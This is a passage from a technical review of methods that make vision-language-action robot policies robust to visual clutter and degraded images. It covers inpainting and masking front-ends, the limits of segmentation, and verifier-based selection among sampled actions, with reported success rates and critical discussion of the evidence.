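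Octo's training images from BridgeData V2 often contained loose objects. Hancock and colleagues therefore suspect that replacing all the clutter with inpainted patches made the image less like the training data, causing a new distribution shift. Editing only the regions with high scores reduces this risk because it leaves more of the original image unchanged.

Removing everything did no such harm to OpenVLA, and the experiments do not show why. OpenVLA may tolerate inpainted patches better because it is about 75 times larger than Octo, builds on a model trained with internet images, and drew only about a sixth of its robot data from BridgeData V2. Its scene was also more cluttered, so removing objects could help more. The task may also matter, since Octo was tested only on the carrot task and OpenVLA only on the eggplant task.

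Later simulated results also differ by task. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, dropped the probe and inpainted every distractor from a set of likely categories. Their method, CGVD, keeps the target, its destination and the robot. When the task was to put a spoon on a towel among 18 similar objects, such as forks and spatulas, CGVD raised π0's success from 43.0 to 77.5 percent over 200 runs. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, CGVD consistently did worse than no remedy. Song and colleagues suggest that moderate clutter resembles the training scenes and gives the policy useful landmarks, and that inpainting sometimes distorts the scene's geometry.

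The quality of the inpainting also matters. When Song and colleagues filled the same regions in the spoon task with a uniform average colour, the success rate was 56.5 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for CGVD and 43 percent with the clutter left in place.

In scenes without distractors, CGVD caused no measurable loss. π0's success rate was 86 percent without CGVD and 90 percent with it for a simple instruction, and 85 and 87 percent for a more complex one. Hancock and colleagues report no runs with BYOVLA in the kitchen without distractors, so any drop it causes on clean images is unknown.

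### When the list is wrong

The eggplant scene contained three silver lids, and GPT-4o often failed to list the ones on the stovetop, even though its prompt included examples. BYOVLA only probes objects that GPT-4o lists, so a missed lid stays in the image however strongly it affects the policy. Hancock and colleagues consider this a likely reason OpenVLA did not fully recover. Grounded-SAM2 can also fail to find an object GPT-4o has listed.

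It would be worse if GPT-4o listed the target by mistake. A policy normally reacts strongly to its target, so the probe would give the target a high score and the program would erase it.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid the target in the image by covering it with the colour of its surroundings in simulated LIBERO tasks. π0.5's average success fell from 87 to 10 percent and OpenVLA-OFT's from 96 to 36 percent.

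CGVD has a safeguard against this mistake. Its segmentation model may, for example, label a spatula as a spoon with a confidence of 0.6 and as a spatula with a confidence of 0.9. CGVD subtracts the second score from the first, and the negative result makes it less likely to choose the spatula as the spoon. It then does not inpaint the object it chose. Without this selection step, success in the spoon task fell from 77.5 to 65.0 percent.

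Removing an object can also make the instruction meaningless, as *IA-VLA* (2025) points out. If the robot is told to pick up the bowl beside the cookie box and a front-end removes the box, the image no longer shows which of two identical bowls is meant.

### Delay and the assumption of a static scene

The GPT-4o query took less than three seconds on average and cost less than one cent. The other steps, from segmentation to inpainting, took about two seconds with Octo. Octo alone runs at 13 hertz, so it could make 26 policy calls in that time. The probe accounts for much of the work. With five regions and five samples per image, it needs 30 action chunks, five for the original image and 25 for the altered ones, and each additional region adds five.

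Repeating all this at every replan would leave the robot standing still most of the time. In most experiments, Hancock and colleagues therefore queried GPT-4o and ran the probe only at the start, then kept the same selection of regions for the rest of the run. Repeating the probe at every step did not raise Octo's success rate. Segmentation and inpainting still have to follow the changing image, because the arm moves in front of the objects. Their time is not reported separately in the paper. CGVD avoids most of this work by inpainting the first image and blending the stored result into each later one. This took 4.9 seconds at the start and then raised the time per step from 317 to 421 milliseconds. However, if someone moves a distractor, the stored background no longer matches the scene.

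Probing only at the start assumes that nothing enters or moves during the task except what the robot itself moves. A burst of new distractors halfway through, as in LIBERO-MAX, would break this assumption. Repeating the probe would not be enough, because GPT-4o's list would not include the new objects.

A single probe also assumes that the policy depends on the same regions throughout the task. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) provides some indirect evidence against this. Kim and Park divided each of 30 LIBERO tasks into phases and reran it many times with OpenVLA-OFT, replacing different combinations of four inputs (the outside camera, the wrist camera, the joint readings and the instruction) in different phases. From the outcomes, they estimated how much each input contributed to success in each phase. In 25 tasks, the input that mattered most changed between phases. In the Object suite,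 for example, the wrist camera was relatively important early on, and the outside camera mattered more towards the end. Kim and Park replaced whole inputs rather than image regions, so a distractor's influence need not change in the same way. But a towel that has no effect while the gripper approaches the carrot could still matter when the gripper approaches the plate.

### What a change in action can reveal

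The sensitivity probe is based on the idea that a region matters if altering it changes the policy's next actions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 can be used to examine this idea more closely.

One difficulty is that the result depends on how the experimenter alters the region. Shi and colleagues covered the target or the gripper in three ways and measured how much the success rate fell in LIBERO. Filling a region with the surrounding colour removes both the object's outline and its appearance, a black patch can leave a rough silhouette, and a mosaic keeps the coarse shape.

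| Policy | Covered region | Surrounding colour (points lost) | Black (points lost) | Mosaic (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Target | 76.5 | 45.9 | 29.2 |
| π0.5 | Gripper | 52.9 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| OpenVLA | Target | 47.8 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| OpenVLA | Gripper | 52.3 | 8.7 | 34.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Target | 60.3 | 47.3 | 18.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Gripper | 3.1 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Covering the gripper with a black patch hardly affected π0.5, but its success rate fell by more than half when the gripper disappeared into the background. Blacking out the whole background lowered the three policies' success rates by 25 to 30 points. BYOVLA has a similar mismatch between test and edit, because it blurs an object to measure its influence and then removes it. The score for the blur may not predict the effect of the removal. BYOVLA measures the score again after recolouring a background, but not after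 removing an object.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, used a slower but more thorough probe. They blurred 100 random combinations of image patches and attributed the resulting changes in π0.5's actions to the blurred patches. This took 5.18 seconds per image, compared with 0.079 seconds for a normal policy call, so they recommend it only for offline analysis. Across 41 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded less often when more of the most influential patches lay on irrelevant parts of the scene (a correlation of −0.77). This fits the reasoning behind BYOVLA, but 23 of the tasks were new to the policy, and their difficulty may explain part of the correlation. When the experimenters altered irrelevant regions, changes in the probe's maps followed changes in the actions more closely (correlations of 0.64 to 0.78) than changes in attention maps did (0.49 to 0.64).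 The comparison is somewhat biased towards the probe, because its maps are computed from changes in action, but it agrees with GradCAM's poor result in the Octo tests.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that the difference between actions is a good measure of an object's influence only if the policy has one main way of doing the task. If the policy varies its route, two sampled action chunks may differ by centimetres regardless of how BYOVLA edits the towel. BYOVLA would then remove objects that don't influence the policy.

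A large change in action can also leave the outcome unchanged, since the policy may correct itself at the next replan. Kim and Park tested how well immediate action changes identify the inputs a policy needs. They ranked the inputs in each phase by how much they changed the action, replaced the top one to five, and recorded how much success fell. On a summary scale where higher is better, this ranking scored 0.670, compared with 0.278 for a random ranking and 0.810 for one based on the outcomes of complete runs. Immediate action change is therefore a useful but imperfect substitute for measuring success. It also takes far less computation than the outcome-based ranking, which requires 2,688 simulated runs for a task with five phases.

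*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) uses a similar comparison for a different purpose. It removes the target instead of the distractors from a copy of the image, then contrasts the action probabilities for the original and edited images to steer the policy towards actions that depend on the target.

Real success rates can also guide the choice of which distractors to remove, as Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues (2026) showed in *StageCraft*. Their system gives a vision-language model videos of earlier runs and their outcomes. The model identifies the sets of distractors with which the policy succeeded most often, and the robot then physically clears away the objects outside the largest such set in the scene. It also removes objects that did not appear in the earlier runs. Because the robot clears the real table, the camera image has no inpainted patches that could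 cause a distribution shift. In three real tasks with distractors and obstructions, this raised the success rates of SmolVLA and π0.5 by 40 points on average, but reasoning and clearing the table added about 200 seconds to each run.

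## Masking everything except the gripper and the target (2025–2026)

BYOVLA alters only the image regions that affect the policy's actions. ARRO, which Mirjalili and colleagues introduced in May 2025, removes everything the task doesn't need. It keeps the pixels of the gripper fingers and the task's objects and pastes them onto the same artificial background in every image. If the masks are right, a new tablecloth or a stray mug cannot influence the policy.

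### From the camera image to the masked image

Suppose the instruction is to push the blue cube that is farther from the yellow cube to a red cross. ARRO uses the first camera image of the run to find out what to keep:

1. For objects with a complicated shape, such as a doll, the detector Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever matches a short text. Such a detector is called open-vocabulary because it accepts free text instead of a fixed list of categories.
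2. SAM 2, a segmentation model that can also follow objects through a video, divides the whole image into regions, and the program prints a number on each.
3. GPT-4o receives the numbered image and the task, and returns the numbers of the gripper fingers, the correct blue cube and the red cross.
4. The boxes and the chosen regions tell SAM 2 what to track.

GPT-4o only has to choose among numbers, which is easier than giving the exact position of a cube. It also interprets "farther from the yellow cube" using the complete image, so the front-end removes the yellow cube only after it is no longer needed to understand the instruction.

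From the second image on, SAM 2 finds the same regions by using its memory of earlier images, and GPT-4o plays no further part. The program merges the object and gripper masks into one mask $S_t$, which is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 elsewhere, and composes the policy's input:

$$\tilde I_t = S_t \odot I_t + (1 - S_t) \odot I_B$$

Here $I_t$ is the camera image, $I_B$ is the artificial background, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pixels on the blue cube keep their camera colour, while pixels on the tablecloth take the colour of the background. The background is a hand-made coloured grid, and Mirjalili and colleagues also tested plain black for comparison.

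Ordinary training images don't show two gripper fingers floating over a coloured grid, so Mirjalili and colleagues masked all the training demonstrations in the same way and trained or fine-tuned every policy on the result. ARRO changes no weights during deployment, but unlike BYOVLA, it can't be added to a finished policy without retraining. The user first has to mask the old demonstrations and train on them once. After that, a new tablecloth requires no new demonstrations or further training.

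### Tests of ARRO

The main tests used a real Franka arm and one external camera. The four tasks were picking up a cube, pushing a cube to a cross, placing a plush octopus next to a doll, and dropping a cube into a box and closing the lid. The policy was a Diffusion Policy, a small model that turns random numbers into actions step by step, much as flow matching does. Mirjalili and colleagues trained it on 90 demonstrations per task. They then changed the background, the table's texture and the robot's appearance, added irrelevant objects, and ran each version 10 times per task.

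On each of four tasks, the policy did worst with unmasked images, better with the black background and best with the grid. With 10 runs, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 16 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 22 points. A difference on any single task could easily be chance unless it is very large, so the consistent order across tasks is better evidence.

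It is not clear why the grid helps. Mirjalili and colleagues suggest that a black background removes useful visual cues and that the grid provides a consistent context. But the grid is identical in every image, so it cannot restore information about the real table. It may make positions easier for the network to read, as grid lines do on a map, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

In the distractor tests, the robot had to push one of two blue cubes, specified by its position (left or right) or by its distance from a yellow cube. ARRO removed the other cubes, which left an image like those in training, and the policy reliably pushed the correct one without retraining. With unmasked images, the policy often chose the wrong cube or switched between cubes. The comparison is uneven because the Diffusion Policy took only images and recent actions as input, so the unmasked version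 received no instruction specifying which cube to push.

A later test with π0 is fairer, since π0 does take instructions as input. Asked to pick up a green cube with a block of another colour nearby, π0 succeeded in 30 percent of runs with unmasked images, 70 percent with black backgrounds and 90 percent with ARRO. If there were 10 runs per version, as in the earlier tests, the last two figures differ by only two runs. This robot also had a wrist camera. In the ARRO version, Mirjalili and colleagues put the grid only in the side camera's image and still used a black background for the wrist camera's.

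They also tested larger changes. In one experiment, policies trained on real images ran in a simulated copy of the scene. In another, policies trained on a simulated Franka ran on a simulated UR5e. The table shows how much of its original success rate each policy kept, with 100 runs in each new setting.

| Policy | Real to simulated: unmasked (%) | Black (%) | Grid (%) | Franka to UR5e: unmasked (%) | Black (%) | Grid (%) |
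|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 99 |
| Octo | 0 | 3 | 5 | 71 | 87 | 87 |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 53 | 55 | 29 | 72 | 80 |

The retained shares in the first experiment are higher than the success rates in simulation. OpenVLA had succeeded in only 4 of 10 real runs, so retaining 55 percent of that rate means succeeding in about 22 percent of simulated runs. The retained share is also uncertain because there were only 10 real runs. If OpenVLA's true success rate on the real robot was one standard error higher, at 55 percent, it retained only 40 percent of that rate.

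The change of arm is a more favourable case, because ARRO removes most of the arm from the image and the Diffusion Policy outputs gripper positions, which mean the same for both arms. Mirage handled such a change by painting the training robot into the image, which required a calibrated camera. ARRO needs no calibration, but it needs a policy trained on masked images. For Octo and OpenVLA, most of the gain came from the masking, and the grid added at most 8 points.

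### Repainting the masks in fixed colours

ARRO copies the target's pixels unchanged, so if the training cube was red and today's cube is blue, the policy receives an unfamiliar blue cube. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, removed this difference as well. They used SAM 3, a newer model that segments everything matching a short text, to produce one mask for the robot or gripper and another for the target. The program then paints each mask in a fixed colour on black, which they call semantic repainting. If the masks do not overlap, the result is

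$$\tilde I_t = M^{r}_t\, c_r + M^{o}_t\, c_o$$

where $M^{r}_t$ and $M^{o}_t$ are the masks for the robot and the object, and $c_r$ and $c_o$ are their colours. A red cube and a blue cube with the same outline now give exactly the same image. The policy learns where things are and what outline they have, but nothing about their colour, texture or shading.

A second version restores some information about shape by filling the target's mask with depth values that another model, Depth Anything 3, estimates from the camera image. The program rescales these values so that the smallest within the object becomes 0 and the largest 1, so they show relative depth across the object's surface but not its distance from the camera.

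As with ARRO, the policy has to be trained on the edited images. Ding and colleagues compared repainting with an ARRO-like version that kept the original pixels on a black background, using the same masks for both. When the target changed colour in a cube-lifting task, success was 75.5 percent with the original pixels and 89.5 percent with repainting. For closing a microwave, the figures were 12.7 and 85.3 percent. The ARRO-like version had no grid, so the comparison shows the benefit of repainting over plain masking, not over ARRO as a whole.

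On a real Franka arm, Ding and colleagues trained each policy three times and ran each trained version 20 times per condition, so each result comes from 60 runs. They used flat colours for touching a marker and the depth version for closing a cabinet.

| Task | Policy input | Training scenes (%) | New surface 1 (%) | New surface 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch marker | Camera image | 61.7 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
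| Touch marker | Repainted | 88.3 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| Close cabinet | Camera image | 85.0 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| Close cabinet | Repainted, with depth | 81.7 | 78.3 | 75.0 |

In the cabinet task, repainting recovered 83 percent of the loss on the first new surface and 73 percent on the second. Performance fell 3.3 points in the training scenes, a drop that chance could easily explain. In the marker task, repainting helped even in the training scenes, perhaps because 20 demonstrations are too few to learn reliably which parts of a full camera image matter.

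Repainting can also remove something the policy needs. In the training scene, SmolVLA closed a simulated grill in 76 percent of runs with ordinary images, 70 percent with flat colours and 72 percent with depth. But its success at closing the microwave rose from 64 percent with ordinary images to 70 percent with flat colours and 84 percent with depth. With new tabletop colours, it closed the microwave in only 4 to 8 percent of runs with ordinary images and in 76 to 78 percent with repainted images with depth. A gain that large would make a small loss in the training scene easy to accept, but a robot that always works at the same table would have only the loss.

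### Time per image

In 2025, Mirjalili and colleagues described ARRO's masking as real-time but gave no frame rate. Ding and colleagues measured SAM 3 at about 15 milliseconds per text prompt on an RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Masking the robot and the target takes two prompts, or about 30 milliseconds per image. Depth estimation takes another 52 milliseconds, for a total of about 82 if the two run one after the other. A robot that replans every half second has time for this, even if its policy takes another 100 milliseconds.

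Video tracking takes longer in tasks with more objects because the computation rises in proportion to their number, according to the model card in *SAM 3* (2025). ARRO also has to wait for GPT-4o at the start of a run. A similar query took BYOVLA just under three seconds. That delay matters little before the first movement, but repeating the query during the task would stop the robot.

### Missed grippers and wrong objects

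General-purpose segmentation models are poor at finding robots. In *RoboEngine*, Yuan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) needed robot masks to paste robots onto new backgrounds for training data. They gave three models the prompt "robot" and 97 test images, and compared the masks with hand-made ones. The models scored 0.28, 0.60 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect, on a variant of the usual measure, intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Yuan and colleagues considered none of the masks usable. After they fine-tuned the best model on their own 3,800 annotated robot images, it scored 0.86.

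Newer segmentation models still have this problem. In a simulated task of lowering a toilet seat, SAM 3 missed the gripper completely (an IoU of 0.0 percent) and scored only 14 to 33 percent on the seat, even with the original colours. Ding and colleagues then fine-tuned a small part of SAM 3 on correct masks from the training scene, and both figures rose to about 99 percent, including under new tabletop colours. Their good results therefore depend on training the segmentation model as well as the policy. In *RobotSeg*, Mei, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that SAM 2 is not adapted to jointed robots and relies on manual prompts, so they built a specialised model from it.

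ARRO's task is easier because it keeps only the gripper fingers. Mirjalili and colleagues also used custom 3D-printed fingers and asked GPT-4o for the "green gripper fingers". Bare metal fingers in front of a grey machine would probably be harder to pick out.

A policy rarely succeeds when the gripper is missing from its input. Policies that Ding and colleagues trained on images containing only the target succeeded at lifting a cube 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent when the images also included the robot. For closing the grill, the figures were 5.3 and 74.7 percent. The policy cannot tell from the target alone how far the gripper still has to move. Joint readings can also provide the gripper's position, but they may not be enough if the policy has learned to rely on the image. Shi and colleagues tested π0.5 with the gripper hidden in the surrounding colour, and its success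 rate fell by more than half. This test is closer to a segmentation failure in use, because π0.5 had been trained with the gripper visible.

If the mask keeps the wrong object, it hides the correct one from the policy. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly picks the blue cube nearer the yellow one. ARRO then removes the correct cube from the image, and the policy pushes the only cube left. A policy that takes instructions as input could still have chosen the correct cube from the unmasked image.

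Semantic repainting has a different weakness because SAM 3 does not support referring expressions such as "the bowl beside the cookie box", and Ding and colleagues merge the masks when several objects match a prompt. With two identical bowls on the table, the prompt "bowl" would give both the target's colour, so the colour would not identify the target.

Masking also removes objects that are irrelevant to the instruction but affect how the arm should move. If somebody puts a box in the arm's path, ARRO and repainting would both remove it from the image, so the policy would plan as though the path were clear. BYOVLA could also inpaint the box, but only if GPT-4o lists it as irrelevant to the task.

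### Segmentation of blurred and noisy images

Mirjalili et al. and Ding et al. tested their methods on altered scenes, not degraded images. If a lens is out of focus, ARRO copies the blurred target into the policy's input, so even a perfect mask leaves the target blurred. Repainting could help more, since the painted image depends only on the masks. If SAM 3 produces the same masks from a blurred image as from a sharp one, the policy receives the same input and the blur does no harm.

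SAM, the first model in the series, performs considerably worse under noise, blur, low light and bad weather, according to *GaRA-SAM* (2025). *PGE-SAM* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in SAM-HQ, a version with finer outlines. *Segment Any-Quality Images with Generative Latent Space Enhancement* (2025) reports tests on everyday photographs degraded with random combinations of blur, noise, resizing and JPEG compression at three strengths. SAM's average IoU across two collections fell from 78.3 percent on clear images to 54.1 percent on degraded ones.

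SAM 2 did better than SAM but also lost accuracy as the damage increased. The table gives its IoU on the two collections, ECSSD and COCO, and the effect of first cleaning the image with a restoration program, PromptIR or DiffBIR. The last row shows GleSAM2, a version of SAM 2 trained to correct its internal features on degraded images.

| Method | ECSSD, mild (%) | ECSSD, severe (%) | COCO, mild (%) | COCO, severe (%) |
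|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 76.3 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 51.8 |
| PromptIR, then SAM 2 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| DiffBIR, then SAM 2 | 80.7 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 56.8 |
| GleSAM2 | 81.8 | 73.4 | 63.4 | 57.2 |

Restoring images with PromptIR made the masks slightly worse, so restoration does not always help a segmentation model. Fine-tuning SAM's mask decoder directly on degraded images raised its IoU on such images to 63.3 percent but lowered it on clear images from 78.3 to 60.7 percent. Correcting the features first avoided this loss and added only 0.06 seconds to SAM's 0.32 seconds per image.

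These figures probably understate the difficulty for ARRO. Each model received three clicks marking the object to segment, so the tests mainly measured how well it outlined that object. In a blurred robot scene, Grounding DINO and GPT-4o would first have to find the right object themselves.

Corruption may damage small details most. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), which concerns satellite and aerial images, points out that corruption can remove the fine structures that separate neighbouring regions. In a robot's camera image, such a structure could be the narrow gap between a gripper finger and the cube it is about to grasp.

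### Why an early mistake can last

ARRO identifies its objects once, in the first image. After that, SAM 2 only follows the regions it was given. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains that the usual tests of SAM 2 measure how accurately and consistently it follows a region, not whether the region is the right object. A tracker can therefore score perfectly while following the wrong cube for the whole run. Its memory makes the error more stable, because it matches each new image to earlier images of the same wrong cube.

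Ding and colleagues apply SAM 3's text prompts to every image separately, so a mistake in one image need not carry over to the next. Suppose a run has 20 replans, and that SAM 3 has a 5 percent chance of a mistake on each image while ARRO has a 5 percent chance on each run. If SAM 3's mistakes are independent, each run has one wrong image on average, and the policy can correct itself at the next replan. ARRO also averages one wrong image per run, but its mistakes are concentrated. On average, 19 out of 20 runs have no wrong images, and the remaining run has 20 and almost no chance of success.

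Separate segmentation loses this advantage when the cause of the error persists. Before fine-tuning, for example, SAM 3 could not find the gripper at all, and a dark room can cause the same error at every replan.

Tracking helps when the image is briefly bad. In one of ARRO's runs, the octopus and the gripper covered part of the doll for several frames, and the doll's mask reappeared correctly once the view was clear. If a lamp fails halfway through a task, SAM 2's memory of the well-lit scene might help it keep the right regions. But if the lamp is off when the run begins, GPT-4o has to choose the regions from a dark image, and turning the light back on does not correct its choice.

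## Sampling several actions and choosing among them (2023–2026)

The masks described above come from vision models that can fail on the same blurred image as the policy. Methods that select or combine action proposals leave the image unchanged. Developers built most of them to make policies more precise on ordinary images, for example by correcting a VLA's tendency to close its gripper a centimetre too early. Degraded images are harder to handle because they affect all the proposals at once.

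### Comparing a new plan with earlier ones

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, combined successive plans in ACT, a small policy for a two-armed robot. ACT predicts 100 actions at a time, or two seconds of motion. The program calls the policy at every control step, so up to 100 overlapping chunks contain an action for the present moment. Temporal ensembling executes their weighted average:

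$$a_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-mi}$$

Here $i=0$ marks the oldest prediction, and a smaller $m$ gives newer predictions more weight. The averaging smooths the motion, and in their tests it raised ACT's success rate by about 3 points.

Temporal ensembling averages predictions made from different images, so it can reduce errors that change from frame to frame, such as those caused by random sensor noise. A smear on the lens appears in every frame and keeps shifting the predictions in the same direction. If the smear appears halfway through a task, the older predictions help for a while. With $m = 0.01$, predictions from clean images still have 62 percent of the weight after one second, but none after two. These older predictions also don't account for anything that has moved since the robot made them. The method calls the policy at every control step, so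 it suits a policy like ACT, which takes about 10 milliseconds per call, but a VLA that takes 100 milliseconds is too slow for a 50-hertz controller.

An average can also be worse than any of the plans in it. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average leads into the obstacle. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by selecting a single chunk. The method, BID, works as follows at each replan:

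1. The policy samples a batch of chunks for the current image. A weaker version of it, such as an earlier training checkpoint, samples another batch.
2. The program measures how far each of the policy's chunks departs from the unexecuted part of the previous one:

$$L_B(a) = \sum_{\tau} \rho^{\tau} \left\| a_{t+\tau} - a^{\text{prev}}_{t+\tau} \right\|$$

3. It then measures how close the chunk is to the policy's other proposals $a^+$ and how far it is from the weaker policy's proposals $a^-$:

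$$L_F(a) = \frac{1}{N}\left( \sum_{a^+} \|a - a^+\| - \sum_{a^-} \|a - a^-\| \right)$$

4. The robot executes the beginning of the chunk with the lowest sum $L_B + L_F$.

The factor $\rho$ is less than 1, so disagreement about the next few actions counts most. If the previous plan passed the obstacle on the left, $L_B$ favours proposals that continue on the left.

This first term can add information that a degraded image lacks, because the previous plan may date from before the corruption. However, the clean plan is the reference only once. At the next replan, the reference is a chunk that the policy computed from a degraded image, although BID chose it partly for its agreement with the clean plan. The second term offers less protection, since both versions of the policy receive the same bad image. If blur shifts most proposals to the left of the bowl, a chunk near the centre of that group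 scores well.

### Using the policy's own confidence

An autoregressive policy assigns a probability to every action token. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that simply executing the most probable proposal is generally ineffective, because fine-tuning often concentrates the probabilities so strongly that repeated samples are the same. Their method, MG-Select, instead measures how much the instruction and the joint readings influence each prediction.

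The policy first samples several token sequences. For each sequence, the program runs the policy again with the instruction, the joint readings or both masked. It then compares the two probability distributions at each token and adds up the differences:

$$C = \sum_i \text{KL}(Q_i \,\|\, P_i) = \sum_i \sum_v Q_i(v) \log \frac{Q_i(v)}{P_i(v)}$$

$P_i$ is the distribution for token $i$ with all inputs, $Q_i$ is the one with masked inputs, and $v$ runs over the possible tokens. The robot executes the sequence with the highest score $C$. The first token has the same two distributions in every sequence, so differences in score come from later tokens, whose distributions depend on the tokens already chosen.

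In an invented example with three possible tokens (left, straight and right), the masked policy gives each a probability of one third. After the opening of proposal A, the full policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which adds 0.51 to the score. After the opening of proposal B, it gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which adds 0.07. MG-Select therefore scores A higher at this token. But if blur moves the peak of 0.8 from "left" to "right", the contribution is still 0.51. Both distributions depend on the camera image, so the score cannot be used to detect a misleading image, a weakness Tent shares.

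Jang and colleagues tested MG-Select with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens, in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. With 30 training demonstrations per task, selection raised success on eight pick-and-place tasks from 5.3 to 7.2 percent. With 300 demonstrations, it rose from 43.2 to 46.5 percent. Also fine-tuning the policy on examples with missing instructions and joint readings brought success to 14.2 percent with 30 demonstrations and 46.9 percent with 300, but some of that improvement may come from the changed training rather than from selection. The best inputs to mask differed between benchmarks, so MG-Select may need tuning for a new set of tasks.

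### Training a verifier on action errors

In *Steering Your Generalists* (2024), Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues trained a verifier by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored robot data without new attempts. The verifier, a value function, takes the image, the instruction and a proposed action and estimates how well the task will go. Their method, V-GPS, ranks the policy's proposed actions by these estimates. They reported that the same value function improved five different policies, but later comparisons were less favourable.

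In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to recognise which of two actions is closer to what a human demonstrator did. For each image in the BridgeData V2 demonstrations, they sampled several actions from a policy and used clustering to reduce them to a few distinct ones. In every pair, the action with the smaller error relative to the demonstrated action was automatically labelled as better. If the demonstrator moved 10 millimetres to the right, for example, a move of 9 millimetres in that direction would be labelled better than one of 4. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling.

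The verifier is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that outputs a score $R$ for an image, an instruction and an action. For a better action $a^W$ and a worse one $a^L$, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( R(a^W) - R(a^L) - \alpha\,(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta)^2 \right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta^*$ is the difference between the two errors and $\hat\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is small when the better action has the higher score and the gap between the scores matches the gap between the errors. Kwok and colleagues also trained a verifier to predict the error itself. In unfamiliar environments, choosing among 64 proposals with the comparison-based verifier gave a 6 percent lower action error.

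When the robot runs, RoboMonkey does the following for each action:

1. OpenVLA samples five actions from the current image.
2. A majority vote decides whether the gripper opens or closes.
3. The program fits a Gaussian distribution to the five displacements and rotations, and draws 16 new actions from it, all with the same gripper command.
4. The verifier scores these 16 actions, and the robot executes the best.

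The Gaussian saves time because drawing from it takes almost no computation. On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, sampling 16 actions from OpenVLA takes 0.72 seconds and scoring them takes 0.35. With the Gaussian, the whole procedure takes about 0.65 seconds, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for a single OpenVLA call. Because OpenVLA predicts one action per call, the robot gets only about 1.5 actions per second with this procedure. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for tasks that need fast control.

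On a real WidowX arm, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60 percent of runs, compared with 35 percent for OpenVLA alone and 30 percent for V-GPS. The four tasks involved unfamiliar instructions, objects, shapes or distractors. With 40 runs per method, the 25-point gain over OpenVLA has a standard error of about 11 points. In SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5 percent of runs, 9 points more than OpenVLA. This comparison somewhat favours RoboMonkey, because Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of samples and reported the best result for each task. After they trained both models further on LIBERO's Long suite, RoboMonkey succeeded in 56.5 percent of runs and OpenVLA in 49.8 percent.

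They also tested a perfect selector, which knows the demonstrated action and always picks the closest proposal, on 1,000 recorded images. With 10,000 proposals, it reduced OpenVLA's action error by 59.3 percent. The error roughly followed a power law in the number of proposals. If that law held from the first proposal on, each doubling would lower the error by 6 to 7 percent. The trained verifier reduced the error by 21 percent with 64 proposals. V-GPS reduced it by only 6 percent, and its choices became worse beyond eight proposals because larger sets more often contained a bad action that the value function overrated.

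The perfect selector did better than OpenVLA even when it chose among just over 100 completely random actions. Random actions do not depend on the image, so blur would not change them, and all the useful information in this result comes from the selector. A real verifier, however, would have to find the good action using the blurred image.

### Adding depth or past outcomes

Two actions can look almost the same in a camera image even though one grasps the cube and the other passes just above it. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its verifier a depth map as well as the image and the instruction. The program uses the camera's calibration to convert each pixel into a point in space and adds these positions to the visual features. The verifier is trained to locate the relevant objects, describe their positions relative to the gripper, and assess whether the action would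 bring the scene closer to the goal before it outputs a score. As with RoboMonkey, the training labels come from each action's distance to the demonstrated one.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues compared several methods on four SIMPLER tasks with eight proposals each. Every figure in the table averages 200 runs.

| Selection method | Success with OpenVLA (%) | Success with π0-FAST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 57.0 |
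| V-GPS | 36.0 | 53.5 |
| RoboMonkey | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| MG-Select | 39.0 | 57.5 |
| VeriSpace | 55.0 | 60.5 |

The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so only VeriSpace's gain with OpenVLA is clearly larger than chance would explain. Without the depth map, VeriSpace reached 42.0 percent with OpenVLA, which suggests that most of its advantage depends on it. On six real tasks with 50 runs each, VeriSpace raised π0-FAST's success rate from 58.3 to 72.3 percent. One OpenVLA call took 0.21 seconds, and the full procedure took 0.62 seconds on one graphics processor or 0.28 seconds on eight.

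Whether depth helps with a degraded image depends on how the depth is obtained. For the training data, Zhao, Guo and colleagues estimated it from the colour image with another neural network, Depth Anything V2. Blur in the image is likely to affect such an estimate. A separate depth sensor could still measure the distance to a bowl in a dark room, where the colour image contains little information.

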